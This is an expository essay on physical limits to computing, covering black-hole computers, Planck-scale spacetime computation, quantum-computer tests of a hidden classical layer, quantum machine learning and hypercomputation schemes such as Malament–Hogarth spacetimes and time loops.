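In his 2000 paper, Lloyd expected compression to help with errors, because a compact machine could send faulty bits out at the speed of light. But a one-kilogram black hole emits only about 10^35 bits a second as Hawking radiation while performing 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Even if the radiation carried nothing but errors, the hole could remove only about one faulty bit for every 5 × 10^15 operations.

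The argument assumes that errors happen at a steady rate. A perfectly isolated hole that followed exact quantum laws would make no errors. Its programmer would still have to prepare the input almost perfectly and keep out stray particles, and no one could reach inside to correct a mistake.

Getting the answer out may be harder still. Harlow and Hayden (*Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, 2013) considered an observer who collects radiation from a partly evaporated hole and tries to extract a particular piece of information before the hole disappears. There are vastly more possible operations on n quantum bits than short programs, so the number of steps a typical operation needs grows exponentially with n. Harlow and Hayden conjecture that decoding the radiation is one of these hard operations.

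The observer can't run the hole's evolution backwards, because the reversed program would have to act on all the bits, including those still inside the hole. The observer could quickly move the radiation's information into a stable memory, but the information would still be scrambled.

Harlow and Hayden support their conjecture with a theorem. *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) explains that a fast method for their general decoding task would let quantum computers solve a whole class of problems, some of which are thought to be too hard for them. Decoding a black hole with the mass of the Sun could take around 2^(10^67) years, but the hole would last only about 10^67 years. *Reframing the Event Horizon* (2023) reports that Aaronson also showed that a fast decoder could invert one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Decoding is therefore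 hard if quantum computers can't invert some of these functions quickly.

These results apply to an observer who has only part of the radiation, but someone running a black-hole computer from a safe distance could wait for all of it. Harlow and Hayden suggest that in a "completely pristine environment" such a person could check in a reasonable number of steps whether the information had survived. Exponentially hard decoding is therefore a less certain obstacle to black-hole computing than Reilly and Lloyd's summary implies.

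However, waiting would help less than it seems to. Running the evolution backwards recovers the input, which the user already knows. Doing so would also require a quantum computer with more than 10^16 qubits, fed by a detector that caught every particle from an explosion as powerful as a 21-megaton bomb. That computer could run the original problem itself. The answer would be easy to read only if the program left it in a simple form, and Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how to write such a program.

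### Farms of small black holes

Dvali and Osmanov are much more optimistic. They argue that any sufficiently advanced civilisation will eventually use black holes in its quantum computers, because nothing else of the same size can store as much information. Other objects can reach a similar limit set by the strength of the force that holds them together, but gravity gives the highest limit, and trying to exceed it turns the object into a black hole.

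They assume that a civilisation wants its answer in about a second. Information starts to emerge from a black hole after roughly half its mass has evaporated, so they choose one with a half-life of one second. It would have a mass of about 1,200 tonnes and be far smaller than a proton. Making it would take as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a week.

| Hole | Bits | Time per flip | In Planck times | Lifetime | Highest error rate |
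|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Planck mass | 18 | 1.5 × 10^-42 s | 28 | 4 × 10^-42 s | no useful limit |
| Half a gram | 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^-38 s | 650,000 | 5 × 10^-29 s | 2 × 10^-9 |
| One kilogram | 4 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^-35 s | 1.3 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^-19 s | 5 × 10^-16 |
| 1,200 tonnes | 6 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^-29 s | 1.6 × 10^15 | about 1 s | 3 × 10^-28 |

For more memory, Dvali and Osmanov recommend using more holes instead of a bigger one. Ten holes store ten times as much as one and take no longer to read, while a single hole with ten times the mass stores a hundred times as much but takes a thousand times as long. They therefore expect "farms" of small holes, which might be detectable from neutrinos with energies near 50 trillion electronvolts. But a farm is a parallel machine, so it gains throughput by giving up some of the tight internal connection that makes a single hole attractive.

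Dvali and Osmanov's case for black holes as dense memory is reasonable if the standard theory of evaporation is right. Their prediction that advanced civilisations will use black holes is much weaker, because it assumes that compactness matters more than control. They explicitly make no assumptions about software and offer no way to program a hole, correct its errors or decode its radiation. Their one-second hole could tolerate only about one error in 3 × 10^27 operations under Reilly and Lloyd's rule.

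Dvali and Osmanov's model also casts doubt on the flip times in the table. Lloyd divides the hole's whole energy equally among its bits. In their model, the energy difference between a stored 0 and a stored 1 is far smaller, so storage takes little energy but is slow. They say this difference sets the minimum time for processing a bit, which for a one-kilogram hole is about 10^-19 seconds, roughly the hole's lifetime. If they are right, each stored bit could change only about once before the hole evaporated. Reilly and Lloyd favour Lloyd's flip time, which is 15 orders of magnitude shorter and fits models in which black holes scramble information very quickly.

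Dvali and Osmanov suggest that clouds of very cold atoms could imitate the way a black hole stores information. Such a device would store much less than a black hole of the same size, but people could build it in a laboratory and control its inputs. Unlike a black hole, it would not have to explode before they could measure its state.

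## Computing in the structure of spacetime

In the boldest version of Planck-scale computing, space and time are themselves the computer, and a superintelligence would write itself into them. No one would have to build this computer, as they would a black-hole computer. The idea assumes both that nature at its smallest scale consists of discrete units that follow simple rules, as Sandberg supposed in his 1998 message, and that something living in the universe could choose what those units do. Physicists have developed the first assumption for more than half a century, but it gives little support to the second.

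### Theories in which the universe computes

In the 1960s, Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built one of the first programmable computers, proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton. Particles would be patterns that move across a grid of cells, as letters move across a scrolling sign. The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin later developed the idea with rules that can also run backwards, so that the grid never loses information.

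Quantum mechanics is the hardest part of physics for such an automaton to reproduce. Experiments on pairs of distant particles find correlations that no automaton of this kind can produce if the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the particles. Gerard 't Hooft, who won a Nobel Prize for work on particle theory, drops that assumption in *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016). In his model, the cells are always in definite states, and quantum mechanics describes the statistics available to observers who can't see those states.

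Stephen Wolfram's physics project, launched in 2020, models space as a network of abstract points instead of a fixed grid. Simple rules repeatedly replace small pieces of the network with other pieces. Wolfram has estimated the distance between neighbouring points at around 10^-93 metres, so the Planck length is far from the smallest length in his theory. None of these theories has yet made a successful prediction that differs from those of ordinary physics.

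### From a computing universe to a programmable one

If one of these theories is true, every laptop already runs on the cells that make up spacetime. That doesn't make it any faster, because a transistor is an enormous pattern of cells and changes only when a vast number of them do. Similarly, hobbyists have built computers out of patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple automaton on a flat grid, and a single step of such a computer can take thousands of updates of the grid.

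Those hobbyists also have the advantage of sitting outside the grid, where they can set any cell they like. A superintelligence would have to work from inside the universe, using tools that are themselves large patterns. The finest tools people have are particle collisions. At the energies of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator, these resolve distances of about 2 × 10^-20 metres. A cube that wide contains some 10^45 Planck-sized cells.

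### One operation in one Planck time

Suppose that engineers could somehow reach the Planck scale and wanted a logic gate that worked in one Planck time. Ng uses both of the limits needed to test this. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, the energy needed is at least h/4t, which for one Planck time is

E = (6.63 × 10^-34) / (4 × 5.39 × 10^-44) ≈ 3.07 × 10^9 joules

This is about the energy in 90 litres of petrol. Dividing it by c² gives its mass, 34 micrograms. A mass m becomes a black hole if it lies within its Schwarzschild radius, 2Gm/c², which for 34 micrograms is 5.1 × 10^-35 metres, or 3.1 Planck lengths.

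The gate has to be much smaller than this, because light must cross it during the step, which limits its width to one Planck length. A sphere that wide has a radius of half a Planck length and could hold only about a sixth of the required mass without collapsing, so known physics predicts that the gate would become a black hole.

A slower gate needs less energy and can also be wider, so the same reasoning gives a shortest step that avoids collapse, which is √(2π), or about 2.5, Planck times. A single gate that took ten Planck times would pass the test. If n bits have to change together, the minimum grows to √(2πn) Planck times, which matches Ng's tradeoff between memory and speed. The calculation therefore excludes only steps close to one Planck time for a single gate, but a useful machine has to operate far from the Planck scale because it needs memory.

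It also rests on assumptions that could fail. One is that each step leads to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan's design doesn't require this, though it still needs space for its qubits. A more serious doubt is whether the formula for the Schwarzschild radius holds at three Planck lengths. The formula comes from general relativity, which nobody has tested at that scale, and the geometry of space there may fluctuate by as much as the black hole's width.

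A theory of quantum gravity could change the result in either direction. In some models gravity becomes repulsive at extreme densities, which might prevent the collapse. If Dvali and Osmanov are right that gravity becomes strong at about ten Planck lengths, the shortest possible step is longer than the calculation suggests. In a 2005 survey of exotic computers, Aaronson called it premature to ask how powerful a computer quantum gravity would allow. Without an accepted theory, physicists don't know which operations are possible, so they have no more reason to expect that new physics will prevent the black hole than that it will make the limits stricter.

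A supporter of 't Hooft's theory could reply that the cells of empty space already update once per Planck time without collapsing into black holes. The calculation does not rule out such updates, because it applies to changes that someone makes on purpose and can detect afterwards. In known physics, a disturbance confined to one Planck length and one Planck time has roughly the Planck energy, whatever the cells were doing before.

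### Writing and reading a cell

Acting on a region one Planck length wide requires a particle with a wavelength about that short. Its energy would be around 10^28 electronvolts, while the Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10^13. A ring with the same magnets would have to be more than 3,000 light years around to reach the higher energy. If each bit took one such particle, writing a gigabyte would use about 1.6 × 10^19 joules, roughly as much energy as humanity uses in ten days.

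Raising the energy further would not give finer control, because a collision beyond the Planck energy should produce a black hole. Adding more energy would make the black hole larger, so it would hide a larger region. Reading a cell has the same problem as writing to it, and the probe would disturb all the neighbouring cells.

Sandberg liked the bottom layer mainly because it has no noise, but this is true only for someone who knows the state of every cell. In a deterministic network each state fixes the next, but to a programmer who controls a few cells and can't see the rest, the activity of the others would be noise. Error correction would require extra cells that the programmer could check and reset, which again means reading and writing at the Planck scale.

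### How long a fast clock can run

A computer also needs something to keep its steps in order. Ng derives a limit on clocks from two competing requirements. The position of a clock jitters because of quantum uncertainty, and a heavier clock jitters less. To stay accurate to within t over a running time T, a clock of mass m needs

t² ≳ ħT/mc²

But a heavier clock also runs into the size limit that Gorelik set for processors:

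t ≳ Gm/c³

Multiplying the two conditions cancels the mass. With the Planck time written as t_P, the result is

t³ ≳ t_P² × T

A clock that resolved single Planck times could run for only about one Planck time. A clock that resolved ten Planck times could run for a thousand, or a hundred ticks. A clock that ran for one second couldn't resolve anything shorter than 1.4 × 10^-29 seconds, or nearly 3 × 10^14 Planck times. A mind that lasted a second and kept time with a single clock would therefore run far slower than Planck speed.

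The mathematical physicists John Baez and S. Jay Olson disputed this limit in 2002. They argued that the derivation assumes a free-floating device, and that fixing the device to a heavy elastic rod would reduce the jitter, so the uncertainty in a distance could be as small as one Planck length. Their objection does not apply to the black-hole calculation for a single gate, which does not involve jitter.

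Ng reaches the same formula by counting operations. He imagines filling a sphere of radius l with clocks that exchange signals for as long as light takes to cross it. The clocks must have too little mass to form a black hole, which limits their energy and therefore limits the number of ticks and signals to 2/π × (l/Planck length)². For a sphere one metre in radius, this is about 2 × 10^69 operations in seven billionths of a second. If every Planck-sized cell in the sphere updated once per Planck time, there would be about 10^140 updates. Even if spacetime computes at that density, a machine that runs on energy in the ordinary way could use only about one in 5 × 10^70 of those updates.

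### Looking for grain in space

Ng then argues that distances themselves fluctuate. The idea goes back to the physicist John Wheeler, who compared spacetime to an ocean that looks smooth from an aircraft but is covered in foam. In Ng's version, a distance l varies by about (l × l_P²)^(1/3), where l_P is the Planck length. For a distance of one metre, that is 6 × 10^-24 metres. A limit on measurement does not by itself imply a real fluctuation, but astronomers can look for one with telescopes.

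Spacetime foam should blur images of distant objects, because different parts of a light wave would get out of step on the way. Ng and colleagues used a Hubble image, taken at a wavelength of 1.6 micrometres, of PKS1413+135, a bright galactic nucleus about four billion light years away. If the foam's fluctuations were completely random from one Planck length to the next, parts of the wave would be out of step by about ten wavelengths, and the image would have a halo. It has none, which rules out that model. Ng's own model predicts a shift of only a billionth of a wavelength, a thousand times too small for Hubble to detect.

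Gamma rays provide a stricter test because their wavelengths are so short. In 2015 Eric Perlman, Ng and colleagues pointed out that ground-based telescopes detect distant quasars at wavelengths near 10^-18 metres. Over the distance to PKS1413+135, Ng's foam would shift such a wave by more than a thousand wavelengths and wash out the image, so the observations seem to exclude this kind of foam too. This does not affect the limit on clocks, which does not depend on the foam being real.

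A regular grid could also make the shortest waves travel at a slightly different speed, as a crystal does with light. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a gamma-ray burst from about seven billion light years away, and its most energetic photon arrived less than a second after the burst began. In the simplest models, this means that any such effect would have to set in at an energy scale above the Planck energy. Physicists also used the Holometer, a pair of laser interferometers near Chicago, to look for a shared Planck-scale jitter in its 40-metre arms, and found none.

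These results rule out only some kinds of discrete spacetime. In causal set theory, for example, the points of spacetime are scattered at random, so no grid picks out a direction or slows down a photon. Spacetime could still be discrete, although it looks smooth in every test astronomers have been able to do.

### A test with quantum computers

In his book, 't Hooft predicts that no quantum computer will ever outperform a classical computer with one memory cell per Planck volume and one operation per Planck time. Katz and Kotler (2026) work out how big a quantum computer would have to be to prove this wrong in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*.

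They begin with an ordinary computer whose parts are a distance l apart and act once every time step. If someone sees only the computer's performance, they can still work out a maximum value for l. The parts can't signal faster than light, so a machine of volume V that does N operations in a time T must have

l ≤ (VcT/N)^(1/4)

For a modern graphics chip, which does 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second, this gives half a millimetre. The chip's parts are actually about 50 nanometres apart, so the result is correct but uninformative.

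A quantum computer could make the number much smaller. The state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers to describe, and Katz and Kotler assume that a successful calculation with n logical qubits is equivalent to at least 2^n classical operations. (A logical qubit is a quantum bit protected from errors, usually by spreading it over many physical ones.) The Planck density of computing, one operation per Planck volume per Planck time, is about 4 × 10^147, or 2^491, operations per cubic metre per second. On that assumption, a successful calculation with 491 logical qubits would match a cubic metre of Planck-scale cells running for a second.

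A hidden classical layer might have more room and time than that, so Katz and Kotler calculate several thresholds.

| What the classical layer can use | Logical qubits needed to exceed it |
|---|---|
| One cubic metre for one second | 491 |
| A 1,000 m³ laboratory for a year | 525 |
| Everything in the laboratory's past light cone | 806 |
| A fully connected laboratory | 1,050 |
| A fully connected universe | 1,609 |

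The past light cone includes every place and time since the Big Bang from which a signal could have reached the laboratory. The layer might have prepared useful results there in advance. In the fully connected cases, every event in the layer takes direct input from all earlier events that could have affected it, and each link counts as an operation. Fewer connections have a smaller effect, with eight inputs per cell raising the laboratory's threshold from 525 to 528. If each cell instead uses every signal that has reached it since its last step, the threshold is 882.

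The thresholds are close together because each extra qubit doubles the classical work. A layer with cells ten times finer than the Planck length would therefore raise the threshold by only 13 qubits in the unconnected cases. Katz and Kotler also use a generous estimate of the hidden layer's capacity, about 10^243 operations in the laboratory's past light cone. Ng estimates from the universe's energy that the universe has performed about 10^122 operations. Katz and Kotler note that such energy-based estimates count quantum operations, whereas theirs counts classical ones.

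Katz and Kotler say that if machines of this size work, they will vindicate quantum mechanics and challenge the current theory of gravity. If the machines keep failing for no apparent technical reason, that may be the first sign that quantum mechanics has limits. Such a sign would be hard to recognise, since engineers can nearly always suspect a fault they have not found. Success would not show that spacetime is continuous, because the machines could also work if spacetime had a discrete layer that was itself quantum. But it would be strong evidence against the classical, noise-free layer that Sandberg wanted to program. It would also remove part of the reason for wanting such a layer, since a machine made of ordinary matter would have outperformed all the Planck-sized cells in the observable universe on some problems.

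### Could the hidden layer take a shortcut?

Katz and Kotler expect the test to come from Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers. Factoring a number of 2,048 binary digits would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. But a correct answer would not prove that anything had done 2^2048 operations. Cryptographers usually estimate that the best published classical method would break RSA-2048 in around 2^112 steps. A cubic metre of Planck-scale cells could perform that many steps in far less than a second.

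Katz and Kotler acknowledge that a classical layer might use far fewer than 2^n steps, but reply that it would have to do more than produce the factors. Builders of quantum computers test the memory, the gates and the parts of the algorithm separately, and can examine intermediate results. A classical layer would have to imitate everything they check, including steps of the quantum algorithm that it did not need. Katz and Kotler think the combined evidence would "tilt the scale in favor of quantum mechanics".

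This reply is persuasive, but it assumes that classical computers can't simulate qubits efficiently, which no one has proved. Every known general method for simulating n qubits on a classical computer takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, but a better one may exist. 't Hooft makes a similar exception for improved classical algorithms in his prediction. If someone built a large enough quantum computer, his supporters would have to claim that nature uses an undiscovered method of simulation, a much weaker position than their current one.

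Factoring RSA-2048 might also fall short of the highest threshold. *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn't* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a 2025 design by Craig Gidney needs about 1,399 logical qubits. That passes the first four thresholds in the table but not the highest, which is for a fully connected universe. As programmers find ways to factor with fewer qubits, breaking RSA-2048 becomes easier and provides less evidence about the Planck scale.

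### Palmer's earlier limit

Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist known mainly for his work on chaos and climate, expects quantum computers to fail sooner because he thinks quantum states themselves are discrete. He makes this argument in *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (Palmer, 2025), which PNAS published in March 2026. Ordinary quantum mechanics describes a qubit with numbers that can take any value, but Palmer allows only fractions with a fixed denominator L, so a qubit carries L bits of information and N qubits carry N × L.

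A full description of N entangled qubits takes 2^(N+1) − 2 numbers, which soon exceeds the N × L bits available. If L were 16, five qubits would have 80 bits for 62 numbers, but six would have only 96 bits for 126. The largest number of entangled qubits that the bits can fully describe is roughly the base-2 logarithm of L.

Palmer calculates L from gravity. A qubit in two states at once can have its mass or energy in two places, and separating the two copies against their mutual gravity would take a tiny amount of energy. L is the Planck energy divided by this amount. For an electron in a quantum dot (a speck of semiconductor that traps it), the energy is 10^-55 joules or less, so L is at least 10^64 and the limit is a little over 200 qubits. Palmer estimates about 300 for photons and 400 for trapped ions. He also calculates an absolute maximum of about 1,000 by assuming that a photon with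 the lowest frequency that fits into the age of the universe is in two places one Planck length apart.

The machine's output would get gradually noisier as it approached the limit, but only when running algorithms such as Shor's that spread the state over all the available possibilities. Palmer uses this restriction to explain why quantum mechanics correctly describes the vast numbers of electrons in a superconductor. The electrons act together, so their state uses very few of the possibilities.

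Ivezic, a security consultant, objects that Palmer takes his formula from a theory in which gravity makes quantum states collapse. In 2021 an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy ruled out the simplest version of that theory by failing to find the radiation that version predicts. Palmer answers that his own theory predicts no such radiation. But then he is using the formula, which is the only source of his numbers, without the mechanism behind it. Ivezic also finds it unclear whether the limit applies to physical or logical qubits. The University of Oxford's *Rational quantum mechanics*, an article about the paper, says that Shor's algorithm will start to fail at a few hundred error-corrected qubits, which suggests that the limit applies to logical qubits.

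Palmer's limit would behave differently from one set by a hidden classical layer. A layer confined to the laboratory should run out of capacity at around 500 logical qubits, and that limit should rise by one qubit each time the machine's volume or running time doubles. Palmer's limit depends on the type of qubit and would not change with running time. Since he expects problems at 200 to 400 qubits, a working machine with 525 would count against both his estimates for current technology and the smallest of the classical layers.

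### How many logical qubits exist

The largest number of logical qubits in any published demonstration by early December 2026 appears to be 96. QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, reports that a Harvard-led team ran algorithms with up to that many and that error rates improved as the system grew. Mikhail Lukin, one of the physicists, told Harvard (2025) that the team had combined all the essential elements of scalable error correction for the first time.

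Other counts are lower, partly because researchers mean different things by a logical qubit. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) used Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 trapped ions. They made 94 logical qubits with a code that can detect errors but not fix them, so they had to discard the faulty runs. With a code that can also correct errors, they made 48, but still kept only 62% of runs after each round of correction. At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would remain after ten rounds. The *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) also gives 48 as the most logical qubits used in complex neutral-atom circuits.

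The type of state also matters. In one experiment, Dasu and colleagues put all 94 qubits into a combination of "all 0" and "all 1". This state is difficult to make, but two numbers are enough to describe it, so making it doesn't test for a limit on states that take 2^94 numbers to describe. An experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago (IBM, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It ran circuits designed to be hard to simulate on 70 logical qubits, with a built-in check on the accuracy of the result, and took about 15 minutes. Storing the 2^70 numbers that describe such a state would take roughly a million times the main memory of a 100-megawatt data centre.

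Future machines also have to run for much longer. IBM's circuits used 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, the hardest operations to protect from errors. Ivezic cites a 2026 design for breaking a widely used elliptic-curve code that needs 2^38 (about 3 × 10^11) comparably difficult gates. Error rates are falling, but the record low that Hughes (2026) reports for Helios in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* is still 0.0005%, or one failure in 200,000.

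Even if a calculation with 96 logical qubits had done the work of 2^96 classical operations in one second and within a cubic metre, Katz and Kotler's formula would show only that the parts of a hidden classical computer were less than eight micrometres apart. Transistors are already much closer together. Under the same conditions, this limit would shrink to the width of an atom at 161 logical qubits and to the width of a proton at about 227.

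## Quantum computers, infinite-step machines and time loops

A faster computer takes the same steps in less time. Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Theorists have also described machines that would answer questions no ordinary computer could ever answer, an ability called hypercomputation.

The best-known question of this kind, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Turing's proof applies to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory, and so to every laptop and data centre.

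Many other problems are solvable in principle but take too long to solve in practice, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This is probably true of NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. A proposed route is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long.

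### What quantum computers speed up

It takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, to describe n qubits, but measuring the qubits yields at most n ordinary bits. Measuring an equal combination of all the answers just returns a random one, so a quantum computer does not simply try every answer at once, as many popular accounts conclude from the number of amplitudes. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel, and a large speedup requires some pattern in the problem.

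Factoring has such a pattern. When the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half the cycle length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number the cycle is far too long to find by listing remainders, but Shor's algorithm makes the amplitudes reinforce one another at values that reveal the cycle's length.

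Quantum computers can also simulate molecules and materials efficiently, because qubits follow the same quantum rules as the particles they represent. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) says that few tasks have an established practical quantum advantage, mainly code-breaking and quantum simulation.

The gain is much smaller for a search with no pattern to exploit. If one of 10^12 keys opens a lock, an ordinary computer may need 10^12 tries. In Lov Grover's quantum method, each key starts with an amplitude of one millionth, and each round raises the right key's amplitude by at most about two millionths. After roughly 800,000 rounds, a measurement almost certainly returns that key. The number of tries falls to about its square root, 10^6.

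No quantum computer can do much better by only testing candidates. As Aaronson explains, the 1994 proof begins by running any proposed search on a list with no right answer. It then marks the item the search examined least as the right answer, and shows that the search needs about √N looks at a list of N items to detect the change. This rules out a fast quantum method of this kind. A fast method that used the structure of an NP-complete problem might still exist, though most researchers doubt it.

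Quantum steps are also slow. If each takes a microsecond, a million take a second, while a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips could make 10^12 one-operation checks in about a nanosecond. At those speeds, the quantum computer would finish first only on searches that would take each machine more than 20 years.

### Would a quantum computer produce superintelligence?

Bostrom linked quantum computing to superintelligence in 1998, and Goertzel and others later made similar predictions. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace some of this optimism to a belief that quantum computers perform hypercomputation. An amplitude can take infinitely many values, which might suggest that a qubit stores infinite information, but they reply that nobody can read out more than one bit per qubit and that the Bekenstein bound limits how much any finite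 device can hold. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer, however slowly, so a quantum computer can't solve the halting problem either.

They are right about hypercomputation, but that doesn't establish their wider conclusion that quantum computers offer no clear path to superintelligence. A machine could far exceed human ability without computing anything uncomputable. People apparently don't compute anything uncomputable either, although Roger Penrose argues that they do.

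Their argument about learning is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, and several studies have found that quantum methods cut the time it takes to choose an action to roughly the square root of the time classical methods take. But the system still has to wait for its surroundings to respond, and the number of trials it needs limits how fast it can learn.

### Quantum machine learning in 2025 and 2026

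Several exponential speed-ups claimed for quantum machine learning have turned out to be smaller. *Universality of Many-body Projected Ensemble for Learning Quantum Data Distribution* (2026) gives two examples, recommendation systems and principal component analysis (a standard way to summarise data), for which researchers found ordinary algorithms that perform about as well as the quantum ones. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that these results reduce the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial without eliminating it, and that they assume the ordinary algorithm can sample the data in a particular way.

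Quantum circuits that learn like neural networks have a different problem, called a barren plateau. As some of these circuits grow, almost every setting of their parameters gives an output near zero, so the output doesn't show which way to adjust them during training. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025) points out that an ordinary program can match such a circuit by always outputting 0.

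Researchers have proved that quantum computers have an advantage in at least one artificial learning task, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a data set whose labels depend on discrete logarithms, which Shor's algorithm can compute. A quantum learner can classify the data accurately, while under that assumption no fast ordinary learner can do much better than guess. Researchers don't yet know whether any natural data set has this property.

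The most important recent result, from Zhao and colleagues, concerns memory rather than speed. Their quantum computer reads one piece of data at a time, slightly rotates the matching part of its state, and discards the data. Over many samples, the rotations add up to a usable quantum version of the whole data set. A program that consults this version ten times needs about a hundred times as many samples as one that consults it once. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of classification and data summary, any ordinary computer needs exponentially more memory to do as well with the same number of samples. The proof does not rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

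They also estimated the memory savings for data on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. They calculated this on ordinary computers, not quantum hardware. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which would take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, less than a thousandth of the main memory in one Rubin chip.

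The saving would matter more for much larger data sets, but the quantum computer still has to read all the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may finish sooner because its gates are faster. Their theorems cover simple classifiers and summaries, not the large neural networks behind language models.

### An infinite number of steps in two seconds

Some writers on hypercomputation imagine a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after, and so on. The times add up to two seconds, by which point the machine has finished infinitely many steps. To solve the halting problem, it would simulate a program and switch on a lamp if the program stopped. If the lamp was still off after two seconds, that would mean the program never stops.

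Aaronson objects that the steps soon become shorter than the Planck time. If step n takes 2^-n seconds, step 144 is the first to fall below that limit, at 4.5 × 10^-44 seconds. If the first step takes a full second instead, this happens only one step later. An H100 chip completes 144 clock cycles in 80 nanoseconds, so the steps before the limit amount to a trivial calculation.

The machine would fail well before then. Its 32nd step would be shorter than one clock cycle of the H100, and its 79th would be shorter than the time light takes to cross a proton. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, halving a step's duration doubles the energy it needs, so infinitely many steps would need infinite energy.

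In a dialogue by the philosopher Mark Hogarth, which Aaronson quotes, a defender of such machines replies that a Turing machine is also an idealisation, since the universe may not last long enough for its longest calculations. Aaronson answers that theorems about Turing machines usually have finite versions that apply to real computers. For example, one theorem implies that solving a certain problem in logic for inputs of size 610 requires a circuit with at least 10^125 gates. An accelerating machine has no useful finite version, because it does nothing remarkable until its steps have become impossibly short.

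Computers that store numbers with unlimited precision have a similar flaw. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that exact arithmetic on such numbers could solve NP-complete problems quickly by packing an enormous calculation into the digits of one number. But a finite device can't hold unlimited digits if the holographic bound is right.

### Watching an endless computation

Relativity could let someone get more steps from a computer without speeding it up. They would leave it running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light and return to find that it had run for much longer than the trip took by their own clock. Aaronson points out that the energy needed grows in proportion to the gain. To gain a factor of a million, a 70-kilogram traveller would need about 6 × 10^24 joules, which is roughly 10,000 years of humanity's present energy use.

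A Malament–Hogarth spacetime would provide an infinite gain. There, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer takes only a finite time to reach a point from which the computer's whole history lies in the past. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) suggests having the computer check every even number above 2 for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, that each is the sum of two primes. The computer would send a signal only if it found an exception, so an observer who reached that point without receiving a signal would know that the conjecture was true.

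Etesi and Németi's *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* describes a version that uses a rotating black hole. In general relativity, such a black hole has an inner and an outer horizon. The computer circles outside while the observer falls in on a carefully chosen path and reaches the inner horizon in a finite time. The singularity, where the equations break down, is a ring, so the observer can avoid it. If the black hole is large enough, the observer could also survive the difference in gravity between head and feet.

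The philosopher Christian Wüthrich (2014) explains why receiving the answer would be harder. Signals sent over an infinite time outside have to reach the observer in a finite time, so later signals arrive closer together and with more energy. The same happens to starlight, which would burn the observer to death unless it faded quickly enough. Nothing marks the inner horizon, so an observer who had received no signal could not easily tell whether the computer had finished. Etesi and Németi suggest that the computer could correct for the increase in energy in advance, for example by sending at a lower frequency, but no transmitter can lower its frequency without limit.

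The scheme would reach the Planck scale in roughly an hour and a half for a black hole of four million solar masses, like the one at the centre of the Milky Way, spinning at 90% of the maximum rate. By the standard formulas, signals near the inner horizon are compressed by another factor of ten for about every two minutes that pass outside. After that hour and a half, a one-second message would arrive in less than a Planck time. The observer would therefore receive about 90 minutes of the computer's work instead of an eternity.

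Hawking radiation is another obstacle, because an evaporating black hole does not give the computer infinite time. Németi and Gyula Dávid proposed feeding the black hole matter to stop it from evaporating. Wüthrich notes that the supply of matter would run out unless the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating.

Even without quantum effects, the inner horizon may not form as the formulas describe, because calculations suggest that the energy piling up there would severely distort spacetime. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) discusses a more general difficulty. In any Malament–Hogarth spacetime, even complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would not determine what happens at the point where the observer learns the answer. Many physicists suspect that such failures of prediction cannot occur in nature.

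Etesi and Németi explicitly limit their claim to classical general relativity, which they show does not by itself forbid hypercomputation. They accept that another theory might give a different answer. Aaronson's objection concerns the actual universe, so both he and they can be right.

### Computers that send answers into the past

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back to its own past. In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) allow only a short calculation inside the loop, so that any extra computing power comes from the requirement that history be consistent. They reject the more obvious approach of running a very long calculation and sending the answer back to before it began, because a calculation lasting 10^1000 years does not become feasible when its answer arrives early.

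In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that whatever enters a time loop must match what comes out, but that it can be a mixture of possibilities. Suppose a time traveller tries to kill her grandfather. Under Deutsch's rule, she is born with probability one half. She therefore goes back and prevents her birth with probability one half, which leaves a probability of one half that she is born.

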